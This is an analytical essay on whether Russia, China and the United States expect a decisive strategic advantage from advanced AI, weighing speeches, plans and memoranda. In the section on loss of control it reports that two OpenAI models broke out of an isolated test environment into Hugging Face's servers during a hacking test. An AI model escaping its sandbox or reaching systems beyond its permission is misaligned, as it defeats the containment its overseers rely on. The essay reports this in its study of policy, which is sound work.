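# Do governments expect a decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI, and are they right to?

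## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how to tell whether governments expect one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea has since spread to strategy papers, and politicians use similar but looser language. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and American politicians now routinely speak of a race with China. Politicians who talk this way may mean the precise, extreme advantage Bostrom described, or they may mean only that AI will be good for growth.

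*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and a few think it has already arrived. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) imagine a gap as wide as the one between people and frogs. The term may not have this meaning in American official documents, because since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress that occurs once AI does the work of improving AI, so that each system helps to build a better one sooner. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the coding agents that AI engineers rely on.

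*Compute* means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the American stock at more than five million AI chips and lists as an open question whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or the world after its invention. It can be slow even for a *general-purpose technology*, one that the whole economy uses. Factory owners at first simply replaced their old central source of mechanical power with electricity, and so gained little from it.

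### The military and economic forms

The military part of a decisive strategic advantage is a *decisive military advantage*, the ability to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear forces, without unacceptable losses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for it. First, capability must leap suddenly. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep rough parity through their own projects, and they would have time to see what was coming and interfere. Second, the new capability must break the nuclear deterrent, since an attacker gains little from beating a country that can still destroy several of the attacker's cities.

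The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, is a useful test of these conditions. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, that its air defences were good, and that Stalin would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. A third thought Washington would have turned down even a 50% chance of hegemony if the alternative was destruction. These are forum comments about a hypothetical, and nobody can settle them. Still, the United States did not end up ruling the world when it alone had a revolutionary weapon, and it is hard to say how much of that was because it couldn't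 and how much because it didn't want to.

*Decisive economic advantage* is a newer term from RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses it for an economic lead that reinforces itself and widens until the rival cannot contest it. The concept falls between Bostrom's insurmountable gap in capability and the sceptics' view that rivals erode every lead through imitation and investment. Such a lead could follow from a strategic one, or it could start small and grow without any intelligence explosion. It would not by itself amount to domination. North Korea's small nuclear arsenal deters countries many times richer, and Sytsma separates the capacity for dominance from the political intent to exercise it.

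Writers also differ on how long the advantage has to last. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), requires only advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely. In practice, a state could make a brief advantage permanent by using it to shut down every rival's programme, but if it did nothing, it would lose the advantage once somebody caught up. Bostrom calls the permanent outcome a *singleton*, a single authority at the top of the world order that can block any threat to its own supremacy.

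### Three strengths of expectation

A government can expect a great deal from AI without expecting a decisive strategic advantage. The weakest expectation is that AI is a transformative technology that will raise productivity, change jobs and reward the countries that adopt it well. A stronger one is that AI gives a military edge, with better intelligence, faster decisions and more effective weapons than a rival has, but the rival can still compete and keeps its deterrent. The strongest is that AI will give lasting dominance, and so a decisive strategic advantage, to whoever gets it first.

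Someone who expects lasting dominance will nearly always expect the military edge and the economic change as well, but it is possible to expect both without expecting dominance. Evidence that a government takes AI seriously is therefore easy to find and is almost no help in judging whether that government expects dominance.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else, and a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over much human work without overturning the geopolitical order. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) separated "wonder weapons", such as a first cyberstrike so thorough that the victim cannot strike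 back in kind, from "systemic shifts", which change the building blocks of military competition, such as the contest between forces that hide and forces that seek. For systemic shifts, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Many of the national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed think this is true of AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast who cannot eat because their "jaw is wired shut".

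Officials rarely say which of these expectations they hold. Suppose a minister opens a research centre by saying, "The nation that leads in AI will shape this century." A treasury official would take this as a promise of economic growth, and a general would take it as a promise of drones and targeting software. A strategist who has read Bostrom would conclude that the losers of the race will have no say in how the century goes. The minister may have meant any of these things, or may have chosen words to please all three listeners.

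Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is just as ambiguous. The word "wins" suggests a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line. Dominance would provide one, unlike GDP growth. But politicians also promise to win trade disputes and news cycles, so the word is only weak evidence that Trump meant dominance.

### Reading words against actions

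In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what shoppers want from what they choose. Economists call this *revealed preference*, in contrast to *stated preference*, which is what people say they want. For governments, the statements are speeches and strategy documents, and the choices are budgets, purchases and prohibitions.

Government statements about AI deserve some suspicion, because a warning about a rival's AI can win votes, defend a ministry's budget or unsettle the rival whether or not the speaker believes it. Statements are better evidence of belief when the speaker gives something up or risks a loss by making them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would leave the sender worse off if it backed down. Its researchers describe four kinds. A government can make a public commitment that is hard to abandon; spend money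 at the outset that it cannot recover, for instance on large testing facilities; take on continuing obligations, such as accounting for the chips in its data centres; or pay up front for something whose cost it may later recover, such as AI models that are easier to interpret.

A government's actions can also be misleading evidence of what it expects. A ban on chip exports may reflect fear of a rival, but it may also shelter a domestic manufacturer or give negotiators something to trade away. Restraint is equally ambiguous. RAND has modelled the choice to race as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risks, so a government could believe fully in the benefit and still hold back for fear of losing control of its own AI. The absence of a secret state project is also weaker evidence than it seems that a government doesn't expect a decisive advantage. *An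 AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons are an outlier, because most military technologies draw on an open industrial base and need secrecy only in the last few steps of production. On that view, a government might expect to get even decisive AI from its country's companies.

To judge whether a government expects lasting dominance or only a military edge, an observer can ask how likely its actions would be under each expectation. The observer might start out thinking the government is four times likelier to expect an edge than dominance. Orders for drones would be about equally likely either way, so they wouldn't change the odds. A total refusal to sell chips to a rival, at heavy cost to the government's own industry, might be six times likelier if the government expected dominance, which should move the odds from four to one against dominance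 to three to two in favour. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the arithmetic explains why heavy spending on military AI can be weak evidence of expected dominance, while a small, painful measure that would be pointless without that expectation can be strong evidence.

Officials within a government disagree about whether AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, and many may have no settled view. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Officials also leave office. Patell and Guest say this makes it harder for a state to reassure its rivals, since its peaceful intentions may change when its personnel do or when it gains great power. So a budget is evidence only of what particular people believed in a particular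 year.

### What a government that expected lasting dominance would do

A government convinced that whoever first has advanced AI will dominate everyone else would expect to lose its independence if it came second. It should therefore act differently from a government that expects a smaller advantage.

| | Expects a transformative technology | Expects a military edge | Expects lasting dominance |
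|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Research grants, training, tax credits | A growing share of the defence budget | Funding at wartime scale |
| Model files | A matter for the companies; open release is welcome | Secrecy for military versions | State secrets; no open release of the best models |
| Chips | Ordinary trade | Licences, with weaker chips allowed | Denial to rivals without exceptions |
| A rival's project | Commercial competition | Spying and countermeasures | Preparations to stop it |

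Wartime scale means something like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb and put speed ahead of saving money. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for AGI modelled on it.

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the files containing them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding attacks by the best-resourced states. In 2025 observers generally put the leading AI companies at level two or three. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from AI would find that intolerable. It would also restrict the movement of researchers and limit outside access to its best models, since a lagging competitor can copy part of a model's ability by training on its outputs,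 a technique called distillation.

Exceptions to chip export controls are better evidence of whether a government expects a decisive strategic advantage than the controls themselves. Export revenue can compensate a country for a somewhat narrower military lead, which is a reason to license some sales, but it can't compensate for permanent subjection. Selling a rival advanced chips for a fee would therefore be hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will bring lasting dominance.

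The most demanding test of whether a government expects a decisive strategic advantage is whether it is prepared to stop its rivals, both before and after someone wins the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that an informed state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might risk cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and chip factories. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could not. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, but they take the danger of preventive war seriously because a perceived threat is enough to cause one. After winning, the leader would have to keep others from catching up. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of racing to explain what good it does to reach AGI first and then let rivals do the same. A government that spends heavily on AI and has no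 answer to that question probably expects an edge rather than a decisive advantage, even if its ministers say otherwise.

The policy Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* is an intermediate case. They want the United States to harden its AI industry against attack and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A government that did this would be acting as if dominance were possible and survivable, which is reasonable if it does not know whether AI will make dominance possible.

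Whether governments expect a decisive advantage from advanced AI affects whether they would ever accept a ban on the most advanced systems, because states give up weapons more readily when they expect little from them. By the time governments agreed in 1993 to outlaw chemical weapons, many armies thought them clumsy and of limited use against troops in protective suits, though public revulsion also helped. The states that rest their security on nuclear weapons have kept them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this link as a game between two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and the loser gets 1 minus W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that does harm C to both states. As W falls, a mutual pause becomes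 stable at lower values of C, so the two sides need less fear of catastrophe in order to stop. When the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, the only stable outcome is a race. The 15 per cent is a rough figure drawn from expert surveys that vary widely, and the real contest has more than two players. But governments act on the W their officials believe in, so a mistaken belief in lasting dominance would block a ban as effectively as a correct one.

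## What Russia and China say they expect

Vladimir Putin made his remark about AI and ruling the world to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, during a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region on the first day of the Russian school year. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces his opening remarks, which don't mention AI. The subject came up afterwards, when he talked with students. In the opening remarks, he told the pupils that some countries had more effective technology and administration than Russia, and that Russia needed qualitatively new advances to keep its sovereignty. He recommended fields including space exploration, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science.

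Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took this to mean that control of AI will be crucial to global power, a much milder claim than the headline. People who quote the sentence usually leave out the rest of his remarks. According to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017), Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". GantNews, an American local news site, carried a fuller version in which he promised that Russia, if it took the lead, would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it already did with nuclear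 technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender.

Taken literally, Putin's sentence expresses the strongest of the three expectations, lasting dominance. His warning about monopoly supports that reading, since it would be unnecessary if a monopoly were impossible. His promise to share AI on the same terms as nuclear technology is weaker than it sounds. Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad and keeps its warheads, so it could export useful AI applications and hold back the rest. But the remark is poor evidence of what the Russian government believed, because Putin was talking to teenagers, he gave nothing up by saying it, and Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019. The stronger half of his prediction about drones, that a side whose drones are destroyed will have to surrender,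 has fared badly in Ukraine, where both armies have lost enormous numbers of drones and replaced them.

Putin's later statements are mostly about Russia's dependence on other countries' AI. In November 2023 he said the West must not be allowed a monopoly on AI, complained that some Western search systems and models ignored or cancelled Russian language and culture, and promised a much more ambitious strategy (Reuters, 2023). A year later, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign-policy gathering, he said AI could not be banned and Russia must develop a "sovereign" AI based on its own algorithms and laws. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the education ministry then rewrote the following Monday's patriotic lesson around quotations from the speech, the first time it had changed the course mid-semester because of something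 the president said. In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on Russian generative AI and again warned against relying on foreign systems.

Russia's weak position in AI partly explains the change of emphasis. Tortoise Media, a British company, placed Russia 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index. Reuters noted that the war in Ukraine had set back Moscow's ambitions, and Western sanctions have made advanced chips harder to get. Putin has little to gain from saying that the leader in AI will rule the world when Russia is so far behind. As worded, the statements since 2023 express the weakest expectation, that AI will be a transformative technology, and a fear that foreigners will control it. Putin may still hold his 2017 view, though, because a leader who believed it but knew he could not win would also oppose a monopoly and want his own system.

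### China's plans, 2017 to 2025

Six weeks before Putin's open lesson, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The council wanted China to match the world's best in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then, the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year and related industries more than 10 trillion. The council also wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and wanted civilian advances to help the armed forces with command decisions, war-gaming and equipment.

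The plan aims for first place in AI, and the planners measured success by output and scientific standing. Achieving that need not amount to supremacy, because a country can have the world's leading AI industry without being able to impose its will on others, as Germany once did with its chemical industry. The planners expected AI to be transformative, but they hoped for a military edge rather than supremacy.

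Xi Jinping made his most detailed statement about AI on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. These sessions, where Xi speaks after an expert's lecture, take place roughly every six weeks, but this was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the account by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called AI a strategic technology that is leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He told his colleagues to face up to the gap with others, master high-end chips and basic software, and build a system of hardware and software that China itself controls. He wanted firms to lead innovation and AI to reach traditional industries. He also spoke of unprecedented risks, for which China needs laws, monitoring and emergency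 plans, and called AI a potential "international public good".

In the English translation that CSET published, Xi wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI", which sounds like an aspiration to dominance. The Chinese word translated as "superiority" is *youshi*. The translator rendered the same word as "advantages" near the top of the document, where Xi speaks of the advantages of China's system for concentrating national resources on a technology. "Win an advantage" would be just as faithful and would alarm far fewer readers. Xi did not suggest that the advantage would be permanent or that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

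These accounts carry more weight than speeches to foreigners, because officials across China treat them as instructions. If Xi wanted a crash programme to build a decisive AI before the Americans, he would have to tell a great many people, and the study session would have been a natural place to do so. He could have given such an order in secret, but his published instructions to officials were to apply AI.

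The State Council set numerical targets for those orders in August 2025, in a plan called "AI Plus". The plan aims for more than 70 per cent of users to have adopted AI agents and the newest smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is meant to have become an "intelligent" economy and society. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. A government sets targets like these when it expects a technology's gains to come as its use spreads. This is the weakest expectation, but China's government holds it firmly.

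### The statements of 2026

In January 2026 Xi called AI "epoch-making". People say the same of the steam engine, which made Britain rich and powerful without giving it permanent control of all its rivals.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has only half a sentence on AGI, about exploring paths towards it, though a commitment to race for AGI would naturally appear there. Most of the plan's AI content concerns data, industry and the expansion of AI Plus, with the aim of a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. The half sentence still matters, since ministries and provinces can use it to justify budgets. But a government that thought its survival depended on reaching AGI first would probably commit to more than exploring.

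*The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (Yang, 2026) is a commentary on the plan, published in a Party journal. Yang regards AI as a general-purpose technology whose ultimate role is as a new tool of production, a Marxist category that also includes the loom and the tractor. He thinks that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement. His list of Chinese strengths starts with electricity, since AI consumes so much of it, and goes on to the country's complete range of industries, its millions of manufacturers and its data. He also acknowledges that foreigners still control the supply of the best training chips, that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks, and that Chinese researchers are better at improving on other people's ideas than at coming up with foundational ones. Yang was one of three experts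 the editors invited to give their views, so the article is only a guide to acceptable opinion.

*High-Level Security to Safeguard the High-Quality Development of AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, calls AI a "key variable" for national security. In official Chinese usage, national security covers the economy, culture, public order and the Party's hold on power as well as military matters, so the phrase is only weak evidence that its author expects a military edge.

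On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference, China's annual showcase for the industry. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control at all times. Qiushi's *Let the Swift Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal, said China would offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and bring its weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries. It also criticised governments that put up technical barriers. Xi was addressing foreign guests whom he wanted as partners, so he was unlikely to announce a plan to dominate them. The speech is therefore weak evidence either way about whether China expects lasting dominance, though it fits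 the view of AI as a source of growth that needs regulation.

### Loss of control and the "intelligence explosion"

Chinese official writing about the dangers of advanced AI became sharper in the second half of 2026. This matters because people who worry about AI escaping human control often expect the same rapid gains in capability that would make a decisive lead possible.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were taking a hacking test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant material. *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), published on Qiushi's website, compared them to an examinee who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in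 physics who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, alongside sceptics such as Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more observers see the risk as real. Zhong proposed guardrails, clear limits on what AI agents may do, and shared rules, and urged every country to encourage open-source AI. Because open-source models are free for anyone to download, this suggests that Zhong does not expect the best models to decide who rules the world.

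By September the tone had cooled. After a week of warnings from Silicon Valley, Chinese officials rejected what they saw as fearmongering, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

Then, on 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* itself published an article on an "intelligence explosion", with a warning that AI might form aims that clash with what people expect of it and put humanity's survival at risk. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers thought it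 expressed the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can mean either an intelligence explosion in the technical sense or only a burst of new capability.

Of all the Chinese statements, this article comes closest to the premises of a decisive strategic advantage. If AI can improve itself explosively, a small lead might turn into a huge one. But the article presents an intelligence explosion as a danger to everybody and doesn't suggest that the first country to set it off would gain power over the rest. It therefore doesn't fit any of the three expectations neatly.

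The article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while the Chinese record of the meeting had little detail. A fortnight later, *Speeding Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (Zhang, 2026), published in People's Daily, still listed systems escaping control as one risk among several, next to false answers and misused data. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, proposed monitoring, audit trails, human backup for high-risk systems and a list of prohibited uses, which are tools regulators also use on the chemical industry. If the Party's leaders had come to expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, Zhang's article did not reflect it.

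### What the Chinese military expects

Chinese military writers are more ambitious for AI than the civilian planners. They divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised war depended on engines and armour, and "informatised" war favoured the side whose networks moved information fastest. In "intelligentised" war, the stage they now expect, algorithms will combine data from many sensors, recognise what the enemy is doing and recommend or select a response, which unmanned systems will carry out. They expect the side that decides faster and better to be able to paralyse its opponent's command system without having to destroy the opponent's forces one by one. Some theorists expect combat to become so fast that commanders will set goals and leave the tactics to machines.

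In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and that China's armed forces risked technological surprise and a widening generation gap in technology. Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress included orders to study intelligentised warfare and speed up work on unmanned combat systems. Liu Guozhi, who then ran the military's science and technology commission, said in 2017 that AI would bring a profound revolution in military affairs. After Xi compared AI to a horse in July 2026, the Chinese military's website soon published a theory article titled *Riding the Swift Horse of AI Well*.

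The theory that warfare is entering a new stage also appeals to an army that is behind. If decades of American investment in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft count for less in the new kind of war, a latecomer that masters it early could overtake the United States without first matching it in those weapons. Chinese officers therefore have a strong reason to promote the theory, which is also a reason to discount it a little, as with any military service's claims about weapons it wants to buy.

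This clearly states the middle expectation, a military edge. The writers want to win a regional war, most obviously over Taiwan, against an opponent with better conventional forces. A decisive military advantage would also require China to be able to eliminate the United States' nuclear weapons, and the doctrine of intelligentised warfare contains no such promise. Chinese strategists have worried more that better American sensors and software might one day find China's own missiles.

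### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Analysts outside China disagree about how far this amounts to a pursuit of AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argued that it does in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025). Its evidence includes a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI Plus plan, which together linked frontier models to industrial upgrading, technical standards and the milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown says that state institutions, elite laboratories and firms are working together, and that Beijing sees AGI and AI adoption as reinforcing each other. It also says Beijing sees AGI as a means of gaining international power, and gives Alibaba's plans for a global network as an example.

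Most other analysts think the same documents put adoption first. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, notes that state television's headline for the April 2025 study session was about self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. *China is running multiple AI races*, also from Brookings, argues that Chinese companies are competing differently from American ones, even as they rush to build world-class models. The consultancy Trivium, the Berlin institute MERICS and the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, also read official plans as being about adoption.

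Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI, a model that does many tasks instead of one. Translators disagreed about which the Politburo meant when it asked officials in April 2023 to pay attention to its development. ChatGPT was five months old at the time, and either meaning fits. An analyst who only counts uses of the term will conclude that the government is turning to AGI, but the surrounding paragraphs are often about its enthusiasm for using chatbots in factories.

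Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. According to a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to that goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told the American journalist Derek Thompson, for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that Moonshot shares it and that other firms talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, without which lasting dominance would be much harder to achieve. A founder's ambitions are also not the state's, although the Party has many ways to direct companies and could adopt those ambitions quickly if it were convinced.

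Even Chinese researchers who believe in AGI tend to expect it to develop slowly through robotics and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to picture a sudden leap in software capabilities, according to an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab that Thompson quotes. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for AI in robots and drones, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. Robots that learn on factory floors over many years would not produce the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage requires. So a Chinese official could sincerely want AGI and spend money on it without expecting it to settle the contest with the United States.

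Qian also suggests that each country sees the future in terms of what it already has. China has an extensive supply chain for robots but too few advanced chips, and the United States is in the opposite position. If she is right, Beijing's preference for adoption is partly a way of coping with its chip shortage. Yang's article supports her by presenting the shortage as a reason to find a cheaper path than the Western one of amassing computing power. Beijing might lose that preference if it had plenty of good chips. Sheehan thinks the difference goes beyond hardware. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge range of industries, and that China's leaders, unlike many Americans, don't judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer.

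The most careful assessment is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It uses four ways of interpreting events in China to examine whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI, as distinct from useful but less capable systems. CNAS concludes that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. This fits the record better than the idea that China is secretly racing to AGI or is completely indifferent to it. The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* article are signs that AGI is gaining priority, but the adoption targets are still the only part of the policy with dates and percentages.

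Chorzempa describes the Chinese laboratories as fast followers, which let the Americans solve the hard problems of alignment and security and expect to build on the results. They may have little choice, given the chips they have. But following is a sensible strategy only if they think there will still be something to win after someone else develops advanced AI first.

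## What the United States and its allies say they expect

American officials write about winning at AI far more often than Chinese officials do, and their language has grown more absolute since 2021. Their instructions to their own agencies have changed much less. Administrations of both parties have mostly told agencies to buy good models, use them and keep others from stealing them.

### From an edge to "dominance"

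Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 the commissioners reported that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They thought China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and called facing an AI-equipped enemy without AI "an invitation to disaster". Their tone was alarmed, but they expected AI to give a military edge, which is the middle expectation. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, a limited goal because a rival two generations behind still has chips. They also warned against comparing the contest to the race to the moon, because AI is not a single breakthrough.

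Joe Biden expressed the same expectation more calmly in his national security memorandum of October 2024. He recalled that American institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain "a decisive edge". These inventions were decisive in the sense that they helped win battles, but they did not hold back a determined rival for long. The Soviet Union launched a nuclear submarine within four years of the first American one and later built its own satellite navigation system. Biden told agencies to adopt advanced models faster and told a civilian standards body to test new ones with the developers' consent.

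A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund its Manhattan Project for AGI, aimed at "racing to and acquiring" the technology. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. No other official American body has come closer to the strongest expectation, lasting dominance. But Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made a weaker claim when he explained the idea to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which falls short of lasting dominance because such a shift can be reversed.

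People outside government have made the full argument for lasting dominance more openly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report in favour of a government role in securing frontier research, starts from private laboratories' belief that they will soon build superintelligence, which could bring "an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it". The report says of the laboratories, "They could be right." It also says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If both judgements are correct, the United States is developing a decisive weapon in laboratories that China has infiltrated, and the request for a Manhattan Project makes sense.

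Donald Trump's second administration spoke of dominance but left out most of that argument. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump signed an order in his first month to "enhance America's global AI dominance" and in July 2025 issued America's AI Action Plan, which proposed nearly a hundred federal actions. In the plan's opening pages, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and his advisers made the comparison with the space race that the 2021 commissioners had rejected.

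Taken literally, this is the strongest expectation, but the advisers also explained what the winner would get. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they wrote, and would reap economic and military benefits. This describes a very successful export industry that brings a military advantage. Trump uses "dominance" loosely, too. His National Energy Dominance Council aims to increase American energy production and exports, not to end the contest between states. The plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which people in China can download. If officials expected the best model to decide who rules the world, they would want to restrict access to it.

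In November 2025 Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in an order declaring America to be "in a race for global technology dominance". The order, which appears in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), launched an Energy Department programme that joins government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. The commissioners of 2024 had wanted a Manhattan Project to build AGI, whereas Trump's programme is for using AI in laboratories.

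The National Security Strategy of late 2025 is the hardest American document to reconcile with an expectation of lasting dominance. It lists AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power", which is the middle expectation, and says the United States wants its technology and standards to "drive the world forward". It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" as an American goal, which would be odd if the government expected AI to provide domination within a few years. But it says the United States must stop anyone else from dominating, so a government that feared China's lead could still race for a decisive advantage purely to deny it to China.

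### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), in which he promises to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Such an advantage is very close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and people looking for proof that the American government expects one are likely to quote this sentence.

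The sentence begins with "Through these efforts", which refers to the efforts listed just before it. Trump will simplify buying and deploying AI, build a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime, work with companies and universities, and train staff to use the systems. The orders that follow are similar.

| Subject | What Trump ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Faster purchasing of the most advanced models from several vendors; shared exchanges for data and models | 120 days |
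| Computing | A roadmap for access to advanced computing, with high-security facilities and an AI test range | 90 days |
| Suppliers | Safeguards so that no company can disable or alter a system without approval; an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly defy the policy, with waivers of up to a year | None |
| Security | Partnerships with willing companies against theft and distillation; baseline security practices | 120 days |
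| Weapons | A revised directive on autonomous weapons | 90 days |
| People | A reserve of outside AI experts; a curriculum for staff | 120 days |
| Rivals | Priority for intelligence on foreign AI | None |

Trump did not order anyone to build AGI or superintelligence, and he defines neither term. He takes his definition of AI from an existing statute, and defines "steerability" and "robustness" at more length. The purchasing order is meant to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what the national security workforce has. Members of the public may therefore have better AI than intelligence analysts. The computing roadmap is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has yet to provide the money.

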